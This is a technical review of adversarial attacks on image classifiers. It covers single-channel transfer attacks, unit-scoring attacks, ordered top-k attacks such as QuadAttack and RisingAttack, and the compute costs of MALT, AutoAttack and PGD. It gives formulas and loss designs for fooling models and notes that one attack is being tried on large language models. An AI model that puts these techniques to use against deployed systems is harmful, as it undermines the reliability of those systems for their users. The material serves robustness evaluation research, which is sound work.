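The 512 short trials take 128 hours of training. If training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, each full run takes about eight hours and all 40 take another 320. The complete set of generators would then take 448 hours, 56 times as long as training a single generator. An attacker who needs only one generator could stop after 136 hours, which is still 17 times as long as one full run.

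Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks improve transfer by using more. Nakka and Alahi give the time for the short trials, but they don't compare NAT with a baseline given the same amount of training, so it is unclear how much of the one-query gain comes from attacking single channels and how much from searching through 512 candidates.

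### Does spreading the attack explain the gain?

Nakka and Alahi's results for channel 241 give some support to their explanation. That channel's generator produces the same circular pattern as LTP and BIA and averages 43.4%, close to LTP's 46%. Thirty-six of the other 39 selected channels do better. This suggests that the whole-layer attack in effect targets a single concept, and that this concept is a mediocre choice.

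The 83% figure is weaker evidence because the units that change most under attack aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, as *SteerTrace* found in robot models. The influential units in those models were also much the same across tasks. Restoring units chosen without data from a task removed as much of the attack's effect on that task as restoring units chosen from all tasks. An attack could therefore leave most units unchanged and still disturb the ones that matter.

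The concentration may also be specific to generators like LTP's. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure the effect of PGD on a ResNet-18. The autoencoders break a layer's output into a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last group of layers, images attacked with PGD activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM barely changes the number. These results count learned features rather than disturbed channels, so they aren't directly comparable with the 83%, but they make it unlikely that every attack on a full objective disturbs only a few concepts.

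A better test of the explanation would compare NAT with a whole-layer attack that has to disturb all channels evenly. If this attack transferred as well as NAT, concentration on one poorly chosen concept would be the problem, and there would be no need to attack single channels. Nakka and Alahi tried only one layer of one surrogate, so another layer might give a different result.

All 41 ImageNet targets are ordinary pretrained models, so these tests don't show whether NAT works against defended ones. LTP's results aren't encouraging, even though it has the highest average of the seven generator attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which doesn't include NAT. An adversarially trained model misclassified 41.1% of LTP's images, compared with 39.7% for the ten-step attack that transferred poorly above. The model would probably have misclassified many of the images in both cases without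 any attack.

### Attacking several units together

NAT tries its channels separately, but a single perturbation can also target several units. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) manipulate units in a public pretrained model to fool models that others have adapted from it for satellite and aerial images. Their attack needs no data from the remote-sensing task, and it works better when it targets several fragile units instead of one. Transfer is easier here than in NAT because an adapted model usually inherits many of the pretrained model's weights.

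DeepFault, an attack from 2019, chooses units by borrowing a method for finding bugs in software. Programmers look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. DeepFault similarly looks for units that are active more often when the model is wrong. Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, present a faster version with two ways of scoring a unit:

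Tarantula = F / (F + S)

Ochiai = a / √(m · n)

F is the share of misclassified images that activate the unit, and S is the share of correctly classified images that do. In the second formula, a is the number of misclassified images that activate the unit, m is the number of misclassified images, and n is the total number of images that activate the unit.

Tarantula and Ochiai can rank the same units differently. Suppose a model gets 900 images right and 100 wrong. Unit A is active on 300 of the correct images and 80 of the errors, while unit B is active on only 5 correct images and 10 errors. Tarantula gives A 0.71 and B 0.95, because B is rarely active when the model is right. Ochiai gives A 0.41 and B 0.26, because B is active on so few of the errors.

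The attack adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring units in one layer and changes the image to raise that sum. Rashedi and Schupp used five units to try to make a MobileNet-V3 trained on CIFAR-10 classify 9,000 images from other classes as class 0. The model assigned 6.7% of the attacked images to class 0 when the units came from an early layer, and 60.2% when they came from a deeper layer. Increasing the number of units from 10 to 50 raised the success rate from 0.6% to 24.1% on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, but made little difference on four of the six combinations of model and dataset.

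It is hard to tell from these rates whether the scores find good targets. Rashedi and Schupp don't compare the chosen units with random ones, and their published algorithm has no step that limits the size of the perturbation. They note that some attacked digits were hardly recognisable and had begun to look like zeros, in which case the model's new answer might be reasonable. The targeted version also computes its scores only from images of the target class, zero. The scores therefore reflect errors in which zeros are mistaken for other digits, and raising the units linked to those errors may not make the model classify other digits as zeros.

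The attack's clearer benefit is that it uses less memory, because it only has to run the layers up to the chosen units. For 1,000 images on each of two larger models, its peak memory use was about a third of FGSM's, but it took roughly 550 seconds instead of 100. Rashedi and Schupp tested each attack on the same model that supplied the scores, so it is still unknown whether units linked to one model's errors are also good targets for fooling another.

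## What changes when an attack must control the top k predictions?

A top-k attack has to meet many conditions with one perturbation, so trying single targets in turn no longer solves the problem. An attacker can cause an ordinary error by getting any one rival class past the true class, so a single successful run is enough. But filling the top five places with chosen classes requires one perturbation that raises all five. The most successful methods use many logits at each step and solve for a change that meets all the conditions together. No published study seems to compare these methods with plain PGD for k above 1.

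### Three versions of the task

The k highest predictions matter when a person or a program sees several of a model's guesses, as in image search. Attackers can aim at them in three ways:

| Version | Goal | Condition on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The true class drops out of the top k | k-th highest wrong logit > true logit |
| Unordered | k chosen wrong classes fill the top k places in any order | Lowest chosen logit > highest other logit |
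| Ordered | k chosen wrong classes fill the top k places in a set order | z_t1 > z_t2 > … > z_tk > every other logit |

An attack that succeeds at the ordered task also succeeds at the unordered and untargeted ones. The unordered task is easier because it accepts any of the k! orders (120 for k = 5).

With C classes, the ordered task imposes C − 1 inequalities. Ordering the k targets takes k − 1, and keeping the other C − k classes below the last target takes C − k. For five targets on ImageNet, that is 4 + 995 = 999 inequalities.

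With 1,000 classes, an ordered top-k attack must satisfy 999 inequalities between logits whatever the value of k, so their number can't explain why the task gets harder as k grows. For k = 1, raising the target's logit far enough satisfies all of them. For k = 2, the second target's logit must be higher than those of 998 classes but lower than the first target's, so raising it too far breaks the order.

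### Why one logit or one feature is rarely enough

*QuadAttack* uses an example with five classes, in which the attacker wants classes 2, 3 and 1 to take the top three places in that order. This requires z_2 > z_3, z_3 > z_1, z_1 > z_4 and z_1 > z_5. Suppose class 4 is the true class and the logits of classes 1 to 5 are 0, 3, 2, 5 and 1.

Changing one logit can't meet all four conditions. Raising class 1 above class 4 also puts it above classes 2 and 3. Lowering class 4 leaves class 5 ahead of class 1, and changing any other logit leaves class 4 ahead of it.

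Shifting one last-layer feature changes several logits, but always in the same proportions. Suppose a feature feeds the five classes with weights 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0 and 0, and the attacker raises it by δ while the other features stay fixed:

| Condition | Gap after the shift | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| z_2 > z_3 | 1 − 0.25δ | δ < 4 |
| z_3 > z_1 | 2 − 0.25δ | δ < 8 |
| z_1 > z_4 | −5 + δ | δ > 5 |
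| z_1 > z_5 | −1 + δ | δ > 1 |

The ordered attack fails because it needs δ to be both below 4 and above 5. The easier attacks succeed. The label flips once δ passes 4, and at δ = 5.5 the top three classes are the intended ones, but in the order 3, 2, 1.

This feature was a lucky choice because it raises all three targets and neither of the other classes. Shifting a single feature can't produce most rankings. As δ changes, any two logits swap places at most once, so one feature can produce at most C(C − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, or 499,501 on ImageNet. Shifting each of ResNet-50's 2,048 last-layer features separately gives at most about a billion rankings. There are about 985 trillion ordered top-five lists without the true class, so these shifts can reach at most roughly one in a million of them.

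In practice, an attack on one hidden unit also changes other features, but an attacker who wants five particular classes in a particular order can't rely on those changes to produce it.

### Pushing the true class out of the top k

The untargeted task is closest to the attacks in earlier sections. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by the k-th highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. This difference extends the margin loss and is positive exactly when the true class has left the top k. The attack is black-box and uses only the model's output probabilities, but an attacker with gradients could run PGD on the same difference.

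PGD on cross-entropy can push the true class a long way down without any special loss. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* records where the true class ended up after ordinary attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. In the table, "9 × 30" means that the attack tried nine weights for the penalty on perturbation size, with 30 steps for each:

| Attack | Success rate | True class still in top 5 | Average rank of true class |
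|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 30 | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| FGSM, 1 step | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so with more steps it stops closer to the decision boundary and leaves the true class near the top of the ranking. PGD uses whatever perturbation budget it has. In the paper's comparison of attacks towards one chosen label, PGD's perturbations averaged 14.2 in L2 length, compared with 0.52 for Carlini and Wagner's attack at 9 × 1,000. Much of the difference in rank may therefore come from perturbation size.

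The loss may matter too. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, argue that common losses lead attacks to fool the network quickly rather than push the true class far down the ranking, and they propose a normalised cross-entropy to correct this. They also find that stronger attacks transfer better when scored by rank, whereas the ten-step attack in the previous section transferred worse than FGSM by ordinary success rates.

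#### When two rivals pull in different directions

*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) adapts DeepFool to the untargeted top-k task. DeepFool moves the input towards the nearest class boundary, which usually only swaps the top two classes, because a step towards one rival class can be a step away from another.

In a two-pixel image, suppose the logits of classes A and B are both 1 below the true class's logit. The gradient of A's logit minus the true class's is (1, 0), and the gradient of the same difference for B is (−0.6, 0.8). Changing the pixels by (1, 0) makes A's logit equal to the true class's but leaves B's 1.6 below it.

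The kFool method scales each rival's gradient to length 1 and adds the results. Here the sum is (0.4, 0.8), and moving in that direction raises both rivals equally relative to the true class. Moving 2.5 times that far, to (1, 2), brings both level with the true class. This perturbation has a length of 2.24, more than twice the length needed to bring either rival level alone. On a deep network, kFool repeats the step with new gradients until the true class leaves the top k.

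Tursynbek and colleagues also use kFool to build universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. One such perturbation, with an L∞ size of 10/255, pushes the true class out of VGG-16's top three for most images. They compare kFool itself with DeepFool and FGSM, which are weak baselines here because neither was designed to control the top k.

### Why working on two logits at a time is slow

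An attacker could also fix one logit difference at a time, adding each change to the same perturbation. In the example, the attacker first moves by (1, 0) to bring A level. B then trails by 1.6, and fixing that sets A back by 0.96. Fixing A again sets B back by 0.58, and fixing B again sets A back by 0.35. The perturbation slowly approaches (1, 2), which kFool reaches in one step.

Carlini and Wagner's attack compares the target's logit with the strongest other logit at each step. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is close to optimal for an ordinary classifier with one target label, but that when the target is a pattern over many outputs, the attack ignores how each step affects the other outputs, which leads to a long, greedy search.

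JMA takes these side effects into account through the Jacobian J, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the smallest perturbation that changes the outputs by d is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

and its squared length is

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

JMA picks the output change d that reaches the target pattern with the smallest such length. The matrix JJᵀ measures how closely the gradients align. If the outputs are the two logit differences in the example and d is a gain of 1 in each, the squared length is 5, which gives the 2.24 above. If B's gradient were (0.6, 0.8), the same gains would need a length of only 1.12.

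#### Evidence from other kinds of classifier

Tondi and colleagues tested two tasks that, like ordered top-k attacks, require many outputs to change together, though they didn't test ordered top-k lists themselves. In one task, each class has a code spanning several outputs, and the classifier picks the class whose code fits best. For traffic signs with 32-part codes, JMA succeeded on 98% of images, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on at most 31%. On CIFAR-10 with shorter codes, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 99% when it had enough steps, compared with 100% for JMA. Working on two scores at a time therefore greatly reduces success on some models and mainly slows the attack on others.

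The other task uses a classifier with 20 separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each type of object that a photograph may contain. JMA changed five chosen outputs without changing the other 15 on 95% of images. It changed ten on nearly 90%, and all 20 on 26%. An extended version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded about 5 percentage points less often with five outputs, about 16 points less often with ten, and never with 20. That version adds up a loss for every output, so JMA's lead comes from accounting for how the outputs interact, not from considering more of them.

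On an ordinary traffic-sign classifier, the two attacks had closer success rates. JMA succeeded 98% of the time, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 82% of the time, with smaller perturbations but far more steps.

### Two losses for an ordered list

*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* introduced two ways to turn the ordered task into a loss. Both attacks minimise the loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The simpler one extends Carlini and Wagner's loss:

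L = Σ_{i=1..k} max(0, max_{j∉{t_1,…,t_i}} z_j − z_{t_i})

This loss sums how far each target trails the strongest class that should rank below it. It is zero when no target trails such a class. In the five-class example, the three terms are 5 − 3, 5 − 2 and 5 − 0, for a total of 10. Class 4 is the strongest competitor in every term, so the attack pushes it down with a weight of 3 and pulls each target up with a weight of 1.

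The loss gives no weight to class 5, although class 5 is also ahead of class 1. It doesn't keep classes 2 and 3 in order either, because that inequality already holds. *QuadAttack* points out that the next step may therefore reorder targets that were in the right order. The loss then penalises the new mistake, so the attack can recover, but recovering uses up steps.

Adversarial distillation instead specifies the probability that the model should give each class for the attacked image. The targets get logits of 10, 9.7, 9.4 and so on. All other classes get low logits, slightly higher if their names are similar in meaning to the targets' names. Without that adjustment, five targets on ImageNet would get probabilities of about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, and the other 995 classes would share 1.5%. The attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities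 differ from the specified ones.

This gives every target a place from the start, but it also requires more than the attacker needs, such as particular gaps between the targets. It may also scale badly. With 20 targets, the last would get a probability of less than 0.1%, so misplacing it would barely change the loss.

On ResNet-50 with five random targets, the extended loss succeeded on 29.3% of attempts at 9 × 30 steps, and distillation succeeded on 80.7%. At 9 × 1,000 steps, both succeeded every time, with average L2 perturbation lengths of 2.16 for the extended loss and 1.35 for distillation. The extended loss can therefore work for k = 5, but it is inefficient.

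Success also depended on the choice of targets. At 9 × 30 steps, the extended loss succeeded on 93% of images when the targets were the five highest-scoring wrong classes, but on 13.4% when they were the five lowest-scoring classes. For distillation, the rates were 99.9% and 68.6%.

### QuadAttack: solving for the features

*QuadAttack* does away with these losses and works with the inequalities themselves. Each step goes like this:

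1. Run the current image through the network to get its last-layer features, h.
2. Find the closest features, h*, whose logits satisfy all C − 1 inequalities with a margin of 0.2.
3. Change the pixels by one gradient step that brings the features closer to h* and keeps the perturbation small.

Finding h* means minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities, which is a quadratic programme. Standard software can solve it exactly because the last layer is linear.

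In the five-class example, the first feature couldn't produce the right order alone, but it can when combined with a second feature that raises only class 2, with a weight of 1. The quadratic programme raises the first feature by 5.2 and the second by 0.5. The logits of classes 1 to 5 become 5.2, 6.1, 5.9, 5 and 1, so classes 2, 3 and 1 are the top three, in the right order, and every gap is at least 0.2.

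Like Suri and Evans's attack on one hidden unit, QuadAttack aims at a target representation, but it can change every entry instead of just one. As with their attack, the network may not be able to produce the target. For example, its quadratic programme allows negative features, although ResNet-50's last-layer features can't be negative. QuadAttack reduces this problem by solving for new target features at every step.

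The table gives success rates on ResNet-50, with the average L2 length of successful perturbations in brackets. Each row uses the same number of steps for all three methods:

| Targets (k) | Steps | Extended Carlini–Wagner loss | Distillation | QuadAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 30 | 99.8% (1.53) | 99.9% (1.48) | 99.9% (1.44) |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 42.2% (3.35) | 95.0% (1.93) | 99.5% (1.61) |
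| 10 | 9 × 60 | 0% | 20.2% (4.53) | 99.9% (1.94) |
| 20 | 1 × 60 | 0% | 0% | 25.5% (7.74) |

The three methods perform almost equally well with one target, but the differences between them grow as k increases. With 20 targets, QuadAttack's success rate was 91.8% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, compared with 59.6% on ViT-B and 75.0% on DEiT-S, which are transformers.

Attacks given the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. On ResNet-50, distillation ran about 13 times as many steps per second as QuadAttack, so it could have taken nearly 800 steps in the time QuadAttack took for 60. Distillation improves a lot with more steps, at least for five targets. Giving both attacks equal time might therefore narrow the gap, but the difference at k = 10 is so large that QuadAttack would probably still lead.

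### RisingAttack: solving for the pixels

The features closest to the current ones aren't necessarily the easiest to produce by changing pixels. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors*, address this with RisingAttack, which applies the inequalities to the pixels directly. It approximates the logits as linear around the current image,

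z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

and looks for the smallest δ that puts the targets in order. It then recomputes J at the new image and repeats. JMA also solves for a small pixel change under a linear approximation.

Using all 999 inequalities would be slow. RisingAttack keeps the k target logits and the 5k highest other logits, and combines the rest into one smooth maximum. With 20 targets, this leaves 121 values and 120 inequalities. The attack first minimizes the change from the current image, which quickly moves the targets into their required positions. Once it has succeeded, it minimizes the change from the clean image instead, to shrink the perturbation.

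The singular vectors in the paper's title are orthogonal pixel patterns. Together, they span every direction that affects the gaps between the chosen logits in the linear approximation. RisingAttack's perturbation is a weighted sum of these patterns. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already used singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians to build universal perturbations.

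PGD's cross-entropy gradient is also a weighted sum, but RisingAttack chooses its weights to satisfy an ordered list of conditions.

The published derivation multiplies the list of inequalities by a rotation matrix and keeps the inequality signs, which isn't valid in general. For example, if one inequality fails by 1 and another holds by 2, a 45-degree rotation can turn these values into about 0.7 and 2.1, so both seem to hold. A step that solves the rotated problem may therefore fail the original one. This weakens the paper's explanation of why the method works, but it doesn't affect the measured success rates, which depend on how the network ranks the classes.

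#### Results up to 30 targets

These are average success rates after 60 steps, again with L2 lengths in brackets:

| Model | Targets (k) | QuadAttack | RisingAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 99.7% (4.00) | 95.6% (1.15) |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 98.7% (6.52) | 99.4% (2.08) |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.4% (10.09) | 83.1% (3.75) |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 20.8% (11.81) | 66.4% (7.03) |
| ViT-B | 5 | 99.8% (3.64) | 57.1% (1.17) |
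| ViT-B | 20 | 78.3% (7.91) | 98.6% (3.76) |
| ViT-B | 30 | 32.7% (9.67) | 95.3% (9.73) |

RisingAttack usually needs a much smaller perturbation than QuadAttack, and it succeeds far more often with 30 targets. But with five targets on ViT-B, it fails on more than 40% of attempts, while QuadAttack almost never fails.

Paniagua and colleagues still count that case as a win for RisingAttack, with a combined score of 1.76, where scores above 1 favour their method. The score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. But the sizes cover only successful attempts, so a method that succeeds only on easy images can seem to need smaller perturbations than it does. A fairer test would compare perturbation sizes on images where both methods succeeded.

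With 20 targets and 60 steps on ResNet-50, QuadAttack's success rate was 25.5% in the 2023 paper and 83.4% in the 2025 paper. The papers used different pretrained copies of the network and different starting perturbations, so results can't be compared across their tables.

Paniagua and colleagues also tried the lowest-scoring classes as targets and found them no harder than random ones for either method. This differs from the earlier results for the extended loss and distillation. Solving for all the conditions at once may make the choice of targets matter less.

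All these results come from image classifiers. According to their university, NC State, the researchers are now testing RisingAttack on other systems, such as large language models.

### Has anyone compared these methods with PGD?

None of these studies tests plain PGD or a sequence of single-logit attacks on ordered lists with more than one target. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* includes PGD only for k = 1. On ResNet-50, ten-step PGD reached a random target label on 88.1% of attempts, while distillation at 9 × 30 steps reached it on 99.9%, with perturbations about a twentieth as long. This isn't a fair test of the losses, because PGD ran for far fewer steps and didn't minimize perturbation size.

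The later studies compare against a narrower set of methods. *QuadAttack* uses the extended loss and distillation as baselines, and Paniagua and colleagues use only QuadAttack. Tondi and colleagues left out PGD and AutoAttack because both would need a new loss for targets that span many outputs.

The extended loss and distillation are the closest stand-ins for PGD, since both follow the gradient of a full loss. Their failures with 10 or more targets suggest that PGD on the same losses would also do poorly in 60 steps. But they must keep the perturbation small while searching, whereas PGD can use its whole budget from the start. Running PGD on the extended loss with an L∞ budget of 8/255 would measure the effect of this difference. A second run could follow only the most violated inequality at each step, which would test a single-target approach on the same task.

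Such a test should include adversarially trained models, where attacking one rival class at a time has often beaten PGD on the full loss. The ordered attacks have so far been tested only on ordinary pretrained classifiers.

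## How do cost and parallel running compare?

Single-target attacks don't inherently need less computation than PGD, and they are no easier to run in parallel. Each step takes about the same amount of computation, and an attacker can run nine PGD restarts in parallel as easily as nine attacks on different classes. MALT, which attacks one class at a time, is about five times faster than AutoAttack, but only because it leaves out most of what AutoAttack does.

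### What one step costs

The usual unit of compute is a pass through the network. A PGD step needs one forward pass for the logits and one backward pass for the gradient, so a 100-step run takes about 200 passes.

Attacking a single logit doesn't reduce the compute per step, because the forward pass computes all the logits anyway and the backward pass starts from one number, whether that is the cross-entropy, a logit difference or a single logit. A logit difference can even take more compute if it is implemented inefficiently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, reports that some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. Attacking a last-layer feature saves very little compute, because only one matrix multiplication separates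 it from the logits.

Faster steps would help both kinds of attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that much of the computation in successive steps is redundant, and this applies to any attack that changes an image gradually.

### Where MALT saves time

Melamed and colleagues count the passes for one image that no attack manages to fool:

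| Attack | Stage | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| AutoAttack | Auto-PGD on nine rival classes | 900 | 900 |
| AutoAttack | FAB on nine rival classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| AutoAttack | Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |
| MALT | Ranking 100 classes | 0 | 100 |
| MALT | Auto-PGD on nine rival classes | 900 | 900 |
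| MALT | Total | 900 | 1,000 |

AutoAttack takes 9,727 passes, 5.1 times as many as MALT's 1,900. The count leaves out the single forward pass that the ranking needs. Both use 1,800 passes for the nine runs of Auto-PGD. AutoAttack uses the other 7,927 on three more attacks, while MALT uses 100 to rank classes by distance divided by speed. The whole saving therefore comes from dropping the other three attacks, since the ranking adds passes. Running only AutoAttack's nine-class stage, with its ordinary logit ranking, would take slightly fewer passes than MALT. MALT's better ranking may still make it safer to drop the other attacks, since MALT fooled the model on every image that AutoAttack did.

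MALT is also expensive compared with plain PGD. Its 1,900 passes would pay for nine and a half PGD runs of 100 steps.

MALT's measured speed-up over AutoAttack averaged 5.1 times on five ImageNet models and 3.5 times on four CIFAR-100 models. The CIFAR-100 figure is lower because an early attack succeeds on more of those images, so they never reach AutoAttack's slower later stages. AutoAttack needs only 200 passes for an image on which its first stage succeeds, while MALT needs at least 300 for any image, with 100 for the ranking and 200 for the first target.

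#### What the dropped attacks contribute

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured AutoAttack's cost stage by stage on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are their L∞ results with random starting points for an adversarially trained WideResNet, a wide convolutional network:

| Attacks run so far | Average passes per image | Total time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 196 | 73 s | 28.6% |
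| + Auto-PGD class by class | 1,440 | 556 s | 32.2% |
| + FAB | 3,290 | 1,257 s | 32.2% |
| + Square Attack | 6,683 | 2,452 s | 32.2% |

The last two attacks took 77% of the time and did not fool the model on any more images. Stopping after the second attack would have made the evaluation 4.4 times faster without changing the ranking. On two other adversarially trained models, stopping there would have made it 3.9 and 4.3 times faster and missed at most one image in 1,000.

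The result was very different for a ResNet-18 whose defence masks its gradients. The two versions of Auto-PGD succeeded on 76.7% of images, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the rate to 86.3%. Croce and Hein included such different attacks for models like this one. MALT has no substitute for Square Attack, and Melamed and colleagues tested MALT only on leading RobustBench models, so although it is faster than AutoAttack, it may succeed less often against defences that mask gradients.

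#### Do forward and backward passes cost the same?

Melamed and colleagues give forward and backward passes equal weight. This favours MALT, because most of AutoAttack's passes are forward passes. If a backward pass took twice as long as a forward pass, the ratio would fall from 5.1 to 4.0.

The timings from Melis and colleagues allow a rough check of this assumption, since Square Attack uses only forward passes and Auto-PGD uses equal numbers of forward and backward passes. The timings imply that a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass on the two larger adversarially trained models and 1.8 times as long on the smallest, so the assumption is reasonable for large networks.

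Forward and backward passes may not always take equally long. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass of the one-step attack FGSM with a linear prediction based on the network's hidden units. The method recovers much of FGSM's success and increases the number of images attacked per second by 532%, to about 6.3 times the original rate. If both passes took equally long, removing one could only double the rate, so either the backward pass took much longer in these tests or the method also saves time in some other way.

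### Total work and waiting time

Running an attack in parallel shortens the attacker's wait but doesn't reduce the computation needed. The steps within a run have to happen in order, because each one starts where the last one ended, but separate runs can happen at the same time. Suri and Evans call their attack "easily parallelizable" across hidden units for this reason, but PGD restarts are just as independent of one another.

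The table compares the total work for one image with the longest chain of passes that have to happen in order, assuming that no attack stops early:

| Attack | Total passes | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | 200 | 200 |
| PGD from nine starting points | 1,800 | 200 |
| PGD on nine rival classes | 1,800 | 200 |
| MALT | 1,900 | about 202 |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks at once | 9,727 | 5,000 |

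An attack on nine targets takes as much computation and time as one with nine restarts. With nine processors, either attack could finish in the time of one run.

With unlimited hardware, MALT would run about 25 times faster than AutoAttack instead of five times faster. The gap widens mainly because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which tests its 5,000 random changes one after another, each starting from the best image so far, rather than because MALT targets single classes. Without Square Attack, AutoAttack's longest chain of sequential passes would be FAB's, at about 300.

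### What limits the gain

#### A processor that is already full

Running nine attacks together saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity. Processing a single small image leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, PGD on CIFAR-10 took 10 seconds with one image at a time and 282 seconds with batches of 128. If both figures are times per batch, the GPU did 128 times the work in 28 times the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different mixes of models.

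Attacking nine classes at once can therefore help an attacker a lot when there is only one image to attack. An evaluator with 10,000 test images can already fill the GPU with different images, so adding nine copies of each one only makes the evaluation take longer.

Software can also prevent efficient batching. With batches of 128, the original version of Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and PGD took 282, although Auto-PGD made fewer passes (1,530 compared with 1,990). With one image at a time, both took 10 seconds. Auto-PGD was probably slower in batches because the benchmark searches for a different ε for each image, and only the library that supplied this version of PGD allows different values of ε within a batch.

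#### Losing the chance to stop early

An attacker who tries the targets one at a time can stop at the first success. Suppose the first target works for 50 of 100 images, and none of the nine works for the other 50. Trying the targets in order takes 50 × 200 + 50 × 1,800 = 100,000 passes, while running all nine at once takes 180,000. On a full GPU, the parallel version would take 80% longer.

Parallel runs waste the most computation when the ranking of target classes is good. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the top three classes accounted for about 99% of successes, so parallel runs against the other classes would rarely have helped. PGD restarts involve the same trade-off, since an attacker can also run them one at a time and stop at the first success.

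Suri's code does not stop early. By default, it puts 16 copies of each of four images into one batch, with a different target unit for each copy. It checks the labels only after the last step, so it completes all 16 runs for each image even if one unit would have been enough.

#### Memory

A backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the GPU has to store them for every copy of the image. Sixteen copies can share one set of weights, but their intermediate values take about sixteen times as much memory as those of one copy.

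This rules out much parallel running on the most computationally demanding defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) attacks defences that process each image through many steps before classifying it. It saves memory by storing few intermediate values and recomputing the others during the backward pass. One PGD experiment takes 4.5 days on one type of defence and 9 days on another. At that rate, attacking nine rival classes in turn, or running nine restarts, could take 81 days on the second type.

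### Did the k-unit attack have a fair budget?

Suri and Evans ran PGD for 100 steps with 20 restarts, or 2,000 steps per image. They don't state how many steps the attacks on single units used, and several numbers are consistent with the code. The script's default of 50 steps per unit overrides defaults of 100 and 200 in two functions.

Counting steps also understates the cost of the unit attack. The code's cross-entropy check on candidate images appears to add another forward pass at every step. Each step would then take three passes instead of PGD's two:

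| Steps per unit | Steps for 16 units | Passes for 16 units | Passes for 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 3,200 | 9,600 | 2,400 |

PGD's 2,000 steps take 4,000 passes. At 100 steps per unit, the sixteen-unit attack uses fewer steps than PGD but more passes. Depending on the setting, its budget was between 0.6 and 2.4 times PGD's.

The most important result doesn't depend on which setting Suri and Evans used. On the sensitivity-trained model, attacking just four units under L∞ succeeded on 56.9% of images, while PGD succeeded on 49.5%. Even with 200 steps per unit, attacking four units takes only 2,400 passes, so extra computation can't explain why PGD did worse unless Suri and Evans used far more steps than any default in the code.

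The L2 result is less certain. Attacking four units succeeded on 36.0% of images, compared with 40.8% for PGD, and attacking eight units succeeded on 42.7%. At 200 steps per unit, eight units would take 4,800 passes, so the unit attack may have done better only because it used more passes.

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the comparison probably makes the unit attack look better than it is. Attacking sixteen units almost matched PGD with 20 restarts, but PGD may have fooled nearly all of those images on its first run. Suri and Evans would need to report success after each restart to show how the two attacks compare with less compute.

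### Equal budgets in AttackBench

Papers often compare attacks with equal numbers of steps, but one attack's step can take more passes than another's. AttackBench instead allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It wraps the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress.

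The benchmark scores attacks by how small their perturbations are. An attack scores 100% if, for every image, it matches the smallest successful perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. It scores zero if it finds nothing within the range of sizes considered. These are the scores for Auto-PGD with and without separate target classes:

| Dataset | Norm | Untargeted | Class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
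| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 95.9% | 98.1% |

Attacking class by class made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by about two points on ImageNet. When Cinà and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 L∞ test one image at a time, the untargeted version scored 98.5% and the class-by-class version 97.7%, though the untargeted version used about 30% more passes. Plain PGD scored 93.6% in that test while using more passes than either. Auto-PGD's changing step size is a likely reason for its lead over plain PGD, since none of the benchmark's top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

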